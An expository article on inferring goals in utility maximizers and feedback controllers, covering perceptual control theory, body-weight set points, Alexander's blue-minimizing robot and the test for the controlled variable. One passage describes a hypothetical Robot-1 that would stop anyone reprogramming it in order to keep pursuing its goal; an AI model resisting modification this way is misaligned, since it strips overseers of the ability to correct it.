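# Inferring the goals of feedback controllers and utility maximizers

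## Utility maximizers and feedback controllers

Psychologists, economists and engineers often explain what an agent does by naming its goal. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat, a thermostat or a chess program. Two mathematical models give the word "goal" an exact meaning. A utility maximizer assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A feedback controller senses some variable, compares it with a reference value and acts to shrink the difference. Economists and decision theorists mostly use the first model, while control engineers mostly use the second. Since 1960 a small school of psychologists has argued that the feedback controller is also the right model for living things.

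The choice of model affects what an observer looks for. An observer studying a rat will try to learn which options it prefers to others if they model it as a maximizer, or what it keeps steady if they model it as a controller. A heated room on a winter night can introduce both ideas.

### The utility maximizer

Outcomes are the ways things may turn out, in as much detail as matters to the agent. A utility function, u, assigns each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent prefers. The agent's beliefs are probabilities: P(x | a) is how likely it takes outcome x to be if it performs action a. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

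EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

The agent takes the action for which this sum is largest.

Suppose someone must set a boiler to high or low at bedtime and cannot change it until morning. The high setting on a cold night, or the low setting on a mild one, gives a comfortable room, with a utility of 10. The high setting on a mild night gives a stuffy room, worth 4, and the low setting on a cold night gives a freezing one, worth 0. If the sleeper puts the chance of a cold night at 0.3, the high setting has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 and the low setting has 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the sleeper chooses low. At a chance of 0.5, the expected utilities are 7 for high and 5 for low, so the sleeper chooses high. The sleeper has the same tastes in both cases but different beliefs, so it is risky to infer a goal from a single choice.

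When outcomes are uncertain, a utility maximizer's choices depend on the relative distances between utilities as well as their ranking. Doubling every utility and adding 100 preserves both, so no choice changes. But if a stuffy room had a utility of 9 instead of 4, the ranking (comfortable, stuffy, freezing) would stay the same, yet at a 0.3 chance of cold the high setting would now have the higher expected utility, 9.3 compared with 7.

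A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face, given what it has observed. "High if the forecast is for frost, otherwise low" is a policy. If an agent acts repeatedly, the outcomes it ranks are whole courses of events, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. The model doesn't specify how the agent finds that policy. The same description fits a program that compares thousands of possible futures before each move and one that looks up its moves in a table its programmer worked out beforehand, as long as both act alike.

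### The feedback controller

The room now has a thermostat that varies its heat smoothly instead of just switching on and off. A feedback loop has no natural beginning, but it is convenient to start with the controlled variable, as the psychologist Richard Marken does in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Here that variable is the air temperature.

A sensor turns the air temperature into a perception, p, the controller's internal measure of it. In a thermostat this is a voltage or the bend of a metal strip; in an animal it would be a rate of nerve firing. A comparator subtracts the perception from the reference signal, r, which specifies the value the perception should have, to give the error, e = r − p. An output function converts the error into an output, o, here heat. The gain, G, is how strongly the output responds to a given error. The output passes through the environment (radiator,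 walls, air) and changes the temperature, which closes the loop. Disturbances, d, such as frost, an open window or a dozen guests, act on the temperature at the same time. A disturbance is any influence on the controlled variable other than the controller's output.

The feedback has to be negative, meaning the error causes output that reduces the error. If the heater is wired backwards, so that a cold room gets less heat, the loop will drive the temperature away from the reference.

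Take the simplest version, with everything measured in degrees and a perfectly accurate sensor. Let d be the temperature that the room would have with the heating off and o the number of degrees that the heater adds. Then

p = o + d
o = G(r − p)

Both equations hold at once, since the heat affects the temperature while the temperature affects the heat. Substituting the second into the first gives p = G r − G p + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

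p = (G r + d) / (1 + G).

With r at 20, d at 5 and a gain of 99, p is 1985/100, or 19.85 degrees. The remaining error of 0.15, multiplied by 99, yields the 14.85 degrees of heating that hold the room there. Then the weather turns milder and adds 5 degrees to d. An uncontrolled room would warm by 5 degrees. This one warms by 0.05, to 19.90, because the smaller error has cut the heating to 9.9 degrees. The effect of gain shows up when r stays at 20 and only G changes:

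| Gain | Temperature when d = 5 | Temperature when d = 10 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 18.5 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 19.85 | 19.90 | 0.05 |

At zero gain, the disturbance alone determines the temperature, and as the gain grows, the temperature moves closer to the reference. It never matches the reference exactly in a loop of this type, because zero error would mean zero heat. Engineers usually remove the remaining error by letting the output build up for as long as any error lasts.

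The disturbance appears in the solution but not in the controller's own rule, o = G(r − p). The thermostat has no outdoor thermometer and no count of the guests, and it would gain little from either. Compare a heater that works by calculation: it estimates d, subtracts it from 20 and supplies the difference. If its estimate is off by 2 degrees, so is the room, and it has no remedy for a window that someone opens after the calculation. The controller needs only the current temperature and the reference. Its output nevertheless follows the disturbance closely. Solving the same two equations for o gives G(r − d)/(1 + G), so the heater supplies 99 per cent of the gap between 20 degrees and whatever the unheated room would have been. (This holds only as long as the equipment can deliver. If d rose to 25, the formula would call for cooling.)

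*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) derives the general form, in which the sensor, the output function, the path back through the environment and the disturbance each have a constant. The worked loop sets all of these to 1 except the output function's. The relevant gain is the loop gain, the product of the first three constants, so it depends partly on the surroundings. If furniture in front of the radiator halves its effect, the loop gain falls from 99 to 49.5 and the room settles at 19.70 degrees instead of 19.85. The controller makes up for most of the change even though it has no record of the furniture.

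These equations describe the state into which the loop settles, but they leave out a problem of timing. If the loop is simulated in steps, computing first the heat from the current temperature and then the temperature from the heat, it can become unstable. Starting from 5 degrees, an error of 15 produces 1485 degrees of heating, the next step produces about 145,000 degrees of cooling, and the swings keep growing. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) shows that the solution is to move the output only a fraction of the way towards its newly computed value at each step. For a gain of 99, a fraction of 1/100 brings the loop to its resting state in a single step, smaller fractions approach it gradually, and at 2/100 the loop begins to oscillate without end. A controller with high gain must therefore respond slowly, and people seem to manage this balance. Powers had subjects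 use a control stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer disturbed it, and estimated that their loop gain was typically at least 30, which put them within about 3 per cent of perfect control.

### The goal in each model

A utility maximizer's goal is a ranking of all possible outcomes. When chance affects the outcome, the goal also has to specify how much better one outcome is than another. For example, a utility function over room temperature and fuel bills either sets a rate at which the agent would trade warmth for money or implies that the agent does not care about one of them.

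A controller's goal is a perceptual variable and a reference value for it, such as room temperature, as measured by a particular sensor, at 20 degrees. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the controller will keep the room at about 18 degrees, with almost no error in the loop. Fuel is not part of the goal unless another loop controls it. A reading of 22 degrees is as much of an error as a reading of 18, whereas an agent that maximized temperature would keep heating. However, a utility function can also peak at 20 degrees, and under some conditions a maximizer with such a function will act identically to a controller.

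### Who sets the reference

In engineering, the user sets the reference, for example by turning a dial to 20, so engineers draw it as an arrow that enters the controller from outside. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used this kind of diagram in *Cybernetics* (1948). Powers held that it misled a generation of life scientists, who mistook the arrow marked "input" for a sensory stimulus.

William Powers founded perceptual control theory (PCT), which holds that living things act to control their perceptions through a hierarchy of feedback loops. In PCT, the organism generates its own reference signals, and no outsider has access to them. "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose," Powers wrote. A reference signal usually comes directly from the next loop up. Powers and colleagues illustrate this with the spinal reflexes, which automatically resist any push on a limb. If the reflex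 is a control loop, the brain can move the limb by changing the reflex's reference, without overpowering the reflex or switching it off. The reflex itself then moves the limb to the new position.

The same equations can describe a person in two ways, depending on whether the reference is placed in the environment or inside the person. In the tracking experiments of engineering psychology, a subject holds a cursor on a mark, and the experimenter counts the distance between them as the error. Powers objected that the subject can keep the cursor anywhere. A pilot who wants to lose height deliberately holds the artificial horizon above the centre mark. The experimenter would then record a large error where the pilot has none, and could only stop the session and persuade the pilot to aim for something else. Marken traces this way of measuring error to manual control theory, which grew up after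 the Second World War around tasks such as flying aircraft and places both reference and error in the person's environment. Powers conceded that this does no harm when the task is to keep aircraft in the air. But it can't be used to find out what a person is trying to do, because it assumes the person's goal from the start.

An observer of an organism therefore has to find out which variable the organism is maintaining, then infer the reference from the value at which it is maintained. The standard test for identifying the variable is to disturb a candidate gently and see whether the organism cancels the effect.

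### Where the models came from

Engineers used negative feedback before it became a theory of purpose. Powers and colleagues trace control engineering to Harold Black of Bell Labs, who realized in August 1927 that negative feedback could make telephone amplifiers almost immune to changes in their vacuum tubes. Engineers first formalized negative feedback control in the 1930s. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and a goal.

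In their short essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used "teleological" only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the error is the difference between the object's current state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. A target-seeking torpedo is teleological in this sense, but a clock isn't, because its orderly movement doesn't work towards any final condition. They also noticed that when patients with damage to the cerebellum try to bring a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings in wider and wider arcs, much as a machine does when its feedback overcorrects.

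Marken complains that the 1943 essay took movement towards a goal as sufficient for purpose. He cites William James's example, in which iron filings move towards a magnet as reliably as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card in the way stops the filings, while Romeo climbs the wall. The complaint is only partly fair, since filings have no error signal and would fail the essay's stricter definition. But the essay does give little emphasis to the evidence for control, which is what happens when something interferes.

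The modern theory of utility dates from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated utility as something that can be inferred from choices between gambles. They proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

Powers began work on feedback in living things at the age of 27 and published a first major paper, with two co-authors, in 1960. *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) sets out the full theory, a hierarchy of feedback loops from muscle tension upwards. Powers warned that the theory does not predict how a particular person will react to a particular event. Powers described it as a model of the organization that makes behaviour possible, and said others would have to supply the content. By Powers's later account, most behavioural scientists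 by 1973 thought of feedback as a fashion of the 1950s. The book still stayed in print for thirty years and kept a small following.

Some of that following was on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. *Controlling your inner control circuits* (Sotala, 2009) presented the self-help writer PJ Eby's idea that people fail to change their habits because inner control loops oppose the change. It described one such loop as monitoring "accomplishments today" and producing anxiety when the total was low. A sceptical reader asked what the theory ruled out. Eby answered that a full network of control loops can compute anything a computer can, so asking for exclusions made little sense. The reader replied that this was equally true of the programming language C, which nobody regards as a theory of human behaviour, and asked for a controlled variable specified exactly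 enough for a computer to recognize. LessWrong's wiki similarly describes the validity of PCT as unclear, partly because PCT does little to narrow down the minds one could build from it.

That objection is strong against loops with names like "accomplishments today", for which nobody has given a unit of measurement. It is much weaker against a single loop with a measurable variable. The equations of the heated room imply that 5 degrees of disturbance will move the temperature by 0.05 degrees, which a thermometer could disprove.

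To infer the goal of an animal, a person or a machine that has learned its behaviour, an outside observer has to work out which intervention, or which record of choices, would reveal it. Anyone who has identified a goal, or is giving one to a machine, also has to decide whether to state it as a quantity to maximize or as a variable to hold at a particular value.

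## What counts as a goal in a feedback loop

A variable that stays steady despite disturbances is the main evidence that a controller is at work. But many things stay steady, or return when pushed, without having a goal in any useful sense. A ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, and a lake keeps roughly the same level from year to year. Other systems produce a result so reliably that an observer mistakes it for their goal, when it is a by-product or the result of a fixed routine. Defining a controller's goal as a reference value for a perceived variable should exclude all these cases, but it is surprisingly hard to make the definition do so.

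### The ball and the nail

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, first describes a control system broadly as a device that holds some measurable property of its environment near a set value, whatever else acts on that property. A nail fits this description because it keeps a plank in place. Kennaway rules out the nail by requiring a control system to draw on an energy source and actively maintain the variable.

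If someone pushes a ball in a bowl sideways with a constant force, it climbs the side until gravity balances the push, and it stays there, off centre, for as long as the push lasts. A small push displaces it in proportion to the force. Kennaway compares this with an integrating controller, whose output o changes at the rate k(r − p), where r is the reference, p is the perception, and k sets the speed of the response. This loop can only come to rest where p equals r, so under a constant disturbance the error shrinks to zero and the output comes to cancel the disturbance exactly.

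Kennaway simulated this controller for 1000 seconds with a randomly wandering disturbance. The disturbance varied 23 times as widely as the remaining error. It had a correlation of −0.999 with the output but only 0.04 with the controlled variable, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a run of that length. The ball's position, by contrast, would correlate almost perfectly with the push.

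This difference is real, but it doesn't separate controllers from bowls, because zero error is characteristic of integrating controllers, and many controllers don't integrate. The thermostat in the heated room, whose output was proportional to the error, never reached its reference either. If the reference stays constant, the room's temperature follows the disturbance just as the ball follows the push, but the effect is reduced by a factor of 1 + G. Making a bowl steeper has the same effect as raising the gain. Kennaway treats the nail as an extremely stiff bowl, and by that measure a nail holds its plank more tightly than most thermostats hold a room's temperature.

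The energy requirement is better at distinguishing the ball from the thermostat. The push lifts the ball and so supplies the energy that returns it to the centre, whereas the thermostat's heat comes from a boiler, not from the frost. But some systems run on a constant supply of energy and hold a variable steady without having a reference.

### Set point or settling point

The human body may be one of these. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, estimate that a typical western European man of 45 who gains half a kilogram in a year has eaten only 0.27 per cent more energy than he used. This might suggest that something in the body measures fat and corrects it. In the set point model, which Kennedy first proposed in 1953, fat tissue sends a signal to the brain, which compares it with a target and adjusts eating and energy expenditure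 to close the gap.

In the settling point model, body weight has no target. Speakman and colleagues explain this with a lake. Rain flows in at a rate that doesn't depend on the lake's depth, but water flows out faster when the lake is deeper, so the level settles where the two flows match. More rain gives a higher level. Similarly, a heavier body uses more energy. Suppose a 70-kilogram person who eats and spends 12 megajoules a day cuts their intake to 9. They lose weight until they spend only 9. When they go back to eating 12, they gain weight until they spend 12 again, which happens at 70 kilograms. To an observer, the body would appear to defend its weight, although nothing in it records 70 kilograms.

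A little algebra shows why a record of weight can't settle the matter. Let the person spend c units of energy a day for each kilogram of weight W, and let them eat a fixed amount I. Their daily surplus is

I − cW.

Now add a set point mechanism, which makes them eat g units more for each kilogram they are below a target T. The surplus becomes

I + g(T − W) − cW = (I + gT) − (c + g)W.

Both expressions are a constant minus a multiple of the weight, so both produce a stable weight and a smooth return after a disturbance. The speed of the return, measured with bathroom scales, can reveal the sum c + g, but not how much of it comes from g. Finding that out requires measuring eating or expenditure separately. *The Dynamics of Human Body Weight Change* (Chow and Hall, 2008) describes a similar problem with a different pair of models. A fixed diet determines a single body composition in one model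 and is compatible with infinitely many in the other, but both can respond identically to a change in diet or exercise.

Supporters of a set point therefore cite how people and animals respond to underfeeding and overfeeding. In the Minnesota Experiment, which Keys and colleagues published in 1950, volunteers on a very low-calorie diet lost a quarter of their weight. When the restriction ended, they regained weight rapidly, which suggests that they overate. The lake model implies that they would instead have returned to their old habits and drifted back. Resting energy expenditure also falls by more during weight loss than the lost tissue accounts for. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes animals that researchers overfed by tube. Afterwards the animals ate less than usual until they returned to their starting weight, and two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to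 35 days. The hormone leptin, which fat cells release, is a plausible signal. People with a defective leptin gene are extremely hungry and obese.

Researchers who study diet and behaviour tend to prefer the settling point, because obesity has spread so widely since the 1980s. Weight also varies with income, marriage, migration and television. Speakman and colleagues point out that if the set point changes with all of these, it isn't fixed. They add that leptin injections reduce weight much less than one would expect if leptin were the main signal in a feedback loop.

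The most informative evidence comes from a disturbance that people don't notice. SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. *SGLT-2i*, a 2025 review, puts the loss at 300 to 360 kilocalories a day and reports that patients lose 50 to 75 per cent less weight than this predicts. With one of the drugs, they seem to eat about 100 kilocalories a day more for each kilogram lost, which is an estimate of g. If expenditure is simply proportional to weight, the 70-kilogram person above has a c of about 41 kilocalories, so extra eating would account for 100/141, or roughly 70 per cent, of the pull back towards the old weight. This fits the shortfall in weight loss, but the agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimate. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition* (2026) notes that the extra intake is inferred from weight records using a mathematical model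 and shouldn't be equated with measured eating. A 24-week trial of one of these drugs found no consistent change in appetite hormones or reported appetite.

Even if the extra eating is real, it doesn't show how strongly the body defends its weight or over what range. Speakman and Hall (2023) describe a continuum of feedback gain, from a set point at one end to purely passive balance at the other. (They call the passive case "dynamic equilibrium" and use "settling point" for the control models, so the term has a different meaning than it did in 2011.) In the dual-intervention point model, the body responds only when weight crosses an upper or lower boundary, and weight drifts with circumstances in between, so the goal would be a range. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, report the main objection: people with obesity often struggle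 to lose even 5 per cent of their weight, although they should be far above the lower boundary. They also accept that stable weight in most adults can be explained without feedback on eating or expenditure. The evidence therefore favours some active control, at least after large losses, but not a single fixed target.

### Side effects of control

Sometimes there is definitely a controller and the observer picks the wrong variable. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat's sensor, the heating turns down and the rest of the room gets colder. Anyone who didn't know about the thermostat would find that lighting candles chills rooms, as reliably as any law of nature. But the cold corner is a side effect. The controller will do nothing if an electric fire warms that corner, provided that the heat doesn't reach the sensor. (Powers used knotted rubber bands to set the same trap for observers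 of people.)

The most conspicuous variable in a feedback loop is often not the goal. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin (2013) imagines plotting the input and output of a thermostat. The room temperature hardly changes while the utility bill goes up and down, so an observer trying to work out what the device does would naturally study the bill, even though the thermostat controls the temperature.

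The candle example comes from a commenter called Richard, responding to *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay Scott Alexander published on LessWrong in 2011. Alexander's robot raises the more awkward question of whether a simple program has a goal at all.

### The blue-minimizing robot

The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and computes the average colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires at the part of the world where the blue appeared, and carries on. The program contains no other instructions. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot exists to destroy blue things. They might guess that it is a surgical robot that kills cancer cells stained with blue dye, or that the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Alexander then adds a module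 with human-level intelligence, which can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. The module might come to the same conclusion and believe that its goal is to rid the world of blue.

If the robot is in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object, it fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. Teaching the intelligent module how projectors work changes nothing, because the module doesn't control the laser. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things look blue, the robot starts shooting yellow things. It doesn't resist having the lens fitted, remove it or correct for it.

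One could write a more elaborate utility function to fit the robot's behavior, with clauses for holograms and lenses, but Alexander regards that as fitting a curve to noise. He thinks it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimizer at all, because it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." The goal belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and was lost when its engineers turned it into code.

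Richard replied that explaining how a mechanism works doesn't show that it has no goal, any more than explaining a rainbow shows that there are no rainbows. In control theory terms, the robot's controlled variable is the number of blue objects and its reference is zero. When the error is positive, the robot fires, which reduces the error. The robot's designers also had a goal, but a different one. The robot would fail against blue objects that resist lasers, but it would still be a control system.

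Alexander answered with Robot-1, which does have the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make cars, it would stop the hacker, since otherwise more terrorists would survive. The original robot would let anyone rewrite its program. Its code also contains no variable for the number of blue objects, and looks like a plain link from a stimulus (seeing blue) to a response (firing).

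A system that acts as a plain link from stimulus to response may still be able to control something. As Richard noted, a thermostat on a workbench is such a link, because the experimenter can set the sensor to any temperature and watch the switch. It controls temperature only when the heat it switches on can reach its sensor. In Yin's biological example, a frog with a severed spinal cord wipes acid off its skin. This looks like a simple reflex, but a control loop with a reference near zero would look the same, since almost any acid would count as an error. An electric fan, Yin's example of a device that controls nothing it senses, turns at the same speed however hot the room gets. Alexander's robot does more than a fan, since blue light triggers its laser and, in ordinary surroundings, the laser removes the blue.

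Richard's reply implies that a goal depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine, and that many very simple devices have one. Both implications seem acceptable. But Richard chose the wrong variable. With the lens on, the robot burns yellow objects and spares blue ones, so it can't be controlling the number of blue objects. With or without the lens, it responds to the blue reading from its own camera, as another commenter suggested. Alexander objected that a robot with that goal would shoot its camera once and then sit still. A maximizer that could consider every way of reducing the reading would do that. But a controller has only the output its builder gave it. A thermostat, for example, doesn't heat its own sensor instead of the room. A better objection is that the robot fires and moves on whether or not the blue has gone, so it barely persists and is a poor example of control.

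Alexander's test, under which a system has a goal only if it protects that goal from interference, has a more serious drawback. It implies that a thermostat has no goal, because a thermostat never resists a hand on the dial. A rat would probably fail too, since it does nothing to guard against a drug that will change its appetite, though rats obviously seek food. Alexander later conceded that the robot has goals in Richard's sense, and claimed instead that those goals are neither reflective nor independent of context. This is true, and it matters for prediction, because someone who knows only that a machine "gets rid of blue things" will mispredict how it responds to the lens, the hologram and the hacker.

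### Optimizing systems

Another approach is to stop asking which part of a system has the goal. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. This means the whole physical system, including both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. One example is a building crew shut in with its materials and a blueprint, because if someone knocks down a wall, the crew will rebuild it. Another is a computer calculating the square root of two by repeated correction, because if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, it will still arrive at the same answer.

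Some hard cases now have clear answers. Billiard balls don't form an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap isn't an optimizing system either, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped. A tree is one, because it grows towards full size after losing a branch or even being cut down to a stump. It makes no sense to ask which part of the tree does the optimizing. Flint says the same of Daniel Filan's question of whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, given that the person couldn't earn any without it.

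Kennaway excludes a ball in a valley, but Flint includes it as a weak case because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot that works to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop it from rolling down. Flint treats the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

The definition therefore can't settle the dispute over body weight, because a body with a set point and a body with only a settling point both return to their old weight, so both qualify. A reviewer on the forum objected that Flint had redescribed what mathematicians call an attractor (Flint acknowledges the connection) and had left out learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Dovetail, a research group that studies the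 theory of agents, also separates agents from balls rolling into valleys, because it says agents are "trying". But "trying" itself needs a definition, and the group says in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimizing system has yet been accepted.

### Whether the goal has to be inside

Control theorists often take for granted that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the state to be reached, and this premise underlies these disagreements. In a thermostat, the position of the dial represents the target temperature.

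Yin gives the best argument for treating the reference signal as the goal. Scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to let the future cause the present. When a thermostat is set to 25 degrees in a room at 10, the state of 25 degrees doesn't exist yet, but the setting does, and it is an ordinary present cause. A falling rock contains no such setting. Treating the reference signal as the goal also lets us ask whose goal it is. Yin, like Powers, places an organism's reference signals inside it, and adds that outsiders can influence them only indirectly, for example by depriving the animal of food. A small change to the reference should also move the resting state while the rest of the loop works as before, a property Flint calls retargetability. Altering a few memory registers can send a robot to a different destination, but to make a ball in a valley settle somewhere else, one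 has to reshape the valley.

The case against begins with the thermostat's own rule, o = G(r − p), which expands to Gr − Gp, a constant minus a multiple of the perception. Any output that falls in a straight line as the sensed variable rises has this form, so one can always write the equation with a "reference", even if no part of the device stores one. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* (2023) presents a model of this sort for rodents. One line shows how much fat an animal ends up with at each level of eating, and it rises. The other shows how much the animal chooses to eat at each level of fat, and it falls, partly because of leptin. Body fat settles where the lines cross. Exercise shifts the first line, so the animal gets thinner and eats more. This is active feedback through a hormone, but the crossing point needn't be stored anywhere.

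A reference may also exist but be impossible to find. Kennaway warns that in a living thing it will be somewhere inside and may be hard to discover. Richard made the same point about deep body temperature, which everyone agrees mammals control. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007) suggests looking instead at behaviour, for different operations that bring about the same outcome. It cites an experiment in which two species of bacteria could exchange versions of an enzyme with quite different structures and still function normally. But the paper defines "the same outcome" relative to an established goal, so an observer would need to know the goal before applying the criterion.

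A stored reference signal is too strict a condition for having a goal and is more useful as a hypothesis about mechanism. An observer can show that an animal actively defends a variable by measuring how it opposes disturbances, without finding a reference signal. To claim that the animal also stores a target value, the observer needs further evidence, ideally a way to shift the target without changing the rest of the loop. Research on body weight hasn't yet shown which variable the body defends. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues list weight, fat, lean tissue and stored carbohydrate among the variables that the body might be regulating. In January 2026, their research institute was still calling for experiments to decide between a fixed target and a tolerated range (Pennington Biomedical, 2026).

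## Finding the variable that an agent controls

Recording every observable variable and looking for correlations is a poor way to find which one a feedback controller controls. The better the controller works, the less its controlled variable moves, and an observer can learn very little from a variable that hardly moves.

### Why watching is not enough

Kennaway's integrating controller is a clear example. The perception p is the sum of the output o and the disturbance d, and the perception in turn drives the output, but the disturbance reaches the output only through the perception. With a gain of 100, a constant reference of zero and a slow disturbance, the correlations are almost the reverse of these causal links:

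| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and perception | Yes | 0.043 |
| Perception and output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the perception | −0.999 |

A longer recording wouldn't help, because the near-zero correlations follow from how the controller works. With the reference at zero, the output changes at the rate −kp, where k is the gain and p is the perception, so the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change, since it passes each level on the way up as often as on the way down. The perception also stays so small that the output must be almost exactly −d, where d is the disturbance. When Kennaway let the reference wander too, only the error drove the output, yet their correlation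 was just −0.002, while the output's correlations with the perception, the reference and the disturbance were about 0.7 in size.

The thermostat in the heated room doesn't integrate, so the room's temperature follows the weather, but at high gain the movements are too small for most thermometers to detect. Real observers also have incomplete records. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the observer could measure all the disturbances except for some that made up a tenth of the variance. This reduced the correlation between the perception and the sum of output and measured disturbance from 1 to 0.13.

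Controllers are a problem for causal discovery, which tries to infer causes from recorded data without experiments. Many of its methods assume Faithfulness, which roughly means that two variables are uncorrelated, whether or not other variables are held fixed, only where the causal diagram requires it. A variable should therefore correlate with anything it affects. The usual defence is that causal routes would cancel exactly only by a remarkable coincidence, but a controller's output cancels the disturbance as part of its normal operation. In Kennaway's example, a method that drops the link between any two uncorrelated variables would connect the disturbance directly to the output and leave out the perception.

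Kennaway reviewed several causal inference methods available in 2013, including some for systems with feedback, and argued that each either ruled out control systems by assumption or inferred the wrong causal relationships in them. The argument was theoretical and used simulated data. Kennaway left open how much controllers distort real analyses, such as those of gene activity or brain scans.

People produce the same pattern, at least in simple tasks. *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes a task in which a participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target while a computer adds a disturbance that moves the cursor. The participant can see the cursor but not the disturbance. In a typical run, the cursor's position accounted for only 5 per cent of the variance in the mouse movements, or 12 per cent after allowing for the best-fitting delay of 600 milliseconds. The mouse movements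 were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. Someone who had only the recordings might conclude that the participant was reacting to the disturbance, even though it was invisible.

An experiment doesn't identify the controlled variable if the experimenter measures only how the agent responds. *More Mind Readings* (Marken, 2001) illustrates this with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter and the subject each put a finger through one of the loops, and the subject tries to keep the knot on a mark. If the bands are alike, the subject's finger moves about as far as the experimenter's. If the subject's band is thicker, their finger moves less. An experimenter who hadn't noticed the knot would report that the subject had become less responsive, even though only the band had changed.

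Suppose the output o and the disturbance d affect the perception p through the constants F and E, so that p = Fo + Ed. A controller with high gain keeps p close to the reference r, so o is close to (r − Ed)/F. The agent's response to each unit of disturbance is therefore about −E/F, and both constants describe the environment. Powers called this the behavioural illusion, because the relation between disturbance and response looks like a law about the organism but mostly describes its environment.

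### The test for the controlled variable

The way round these problems is to disturb a variable deliberately and watch the variable itself as well as the agent's response. A fugitive who suspects that the car behind is tailing them can do this by taking a few random turns. If the car was only going the same way, it will soon disappear from the mirror. Powers named the general method the test for the controlled variable. Put together from the accounts that Marken and Kennaway give of it, the procedure is:

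1. Propose a variable that the agent may be controlling.
2. Work out how far a particular disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Measure how far the variable actually moves, and compare this with the prediction.
5. If it moves much less than predicted, find what is opposing the disturbance and check that it comes from the agent.
6. Check that the agent can sense the variable, for example by blocking its view to see whether the opposition stops.
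7. If the variable fails, revise the proposal and start again. If it passes, try other disturbances.

The comparison in step 4 yields a number. In the simple loop of the heated room, feedback shrinks the effect of a disturbance by a factor of 1 + G, so

observed effect / predicted effect = 1/(1 + G).

The ratio is 1 if the variable is uncontrolled and approaches 0 as the agent's gain rises, so an observer can infer from it how strongly the agent controls the variable.

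Unlike most psychology experiments, this test looks for a treatment that has little effect, which makes step 2 essential. Opening a window on a warm evening won't cool a room whether or not it has a thermostat, so the steady temperature wouldn't be evidence of control. Kennaway therefore asks for a visible physical mechanism by which the disturbance should have changed the variable. Marken argues that, given such a mechanism, researchers lose nothing by testing something that turns out not to be a controller. If they tilt a slope to see whether a rolling ball controls its acceleration, the acceleration will change exactly as Newton's laws predict, and they will have learned the same thing they would have learned from an ordinary experiment.

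Step 5 rules out a nailed plank, or the weight of a body with no set point, both of which would pass the first four steps. The experimenter must find an action that varies to oppose the disturbance, such as burning fuel or eating more or less, and show that the stability depends on it.

### What people see when they watch

Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, used the rubber bands to test how well people can identify someone else's goal by watching. They filmed two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen through one loop of the knotted bands. The person on the right moved their pen freely. The person on the left had secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board. To do this, they had to pull against every movement of the other pen, so they drew a mirror image of the other person's line, and the two lines together looked a bit like two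 kangaroos boxing.

The researchers showed the 32-second film to 102 visitors at university open days and asked them what the person on the left had been told to do. Nobody answered correctly, and 96 named a side effect as the goal. Their answers included drawing a kangaroo, drawing a map of Crete and doing the opposite of the person on the right.

In an online version, 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before answered the same question, and 26 (13 per cent) were right. This time the description of the film mentioned the knot in the rubber band, which may explain some of the improvement, although the two samples also differed in other ways. Profession made no difference to the chance of a correct answer among everyone who completed the survey, 34 of whom worked in mental health. When the researchers revealed the answer and invited the newcomers to watch again, 139 of the 203 (68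 per cent) rated it as likely to be correct.

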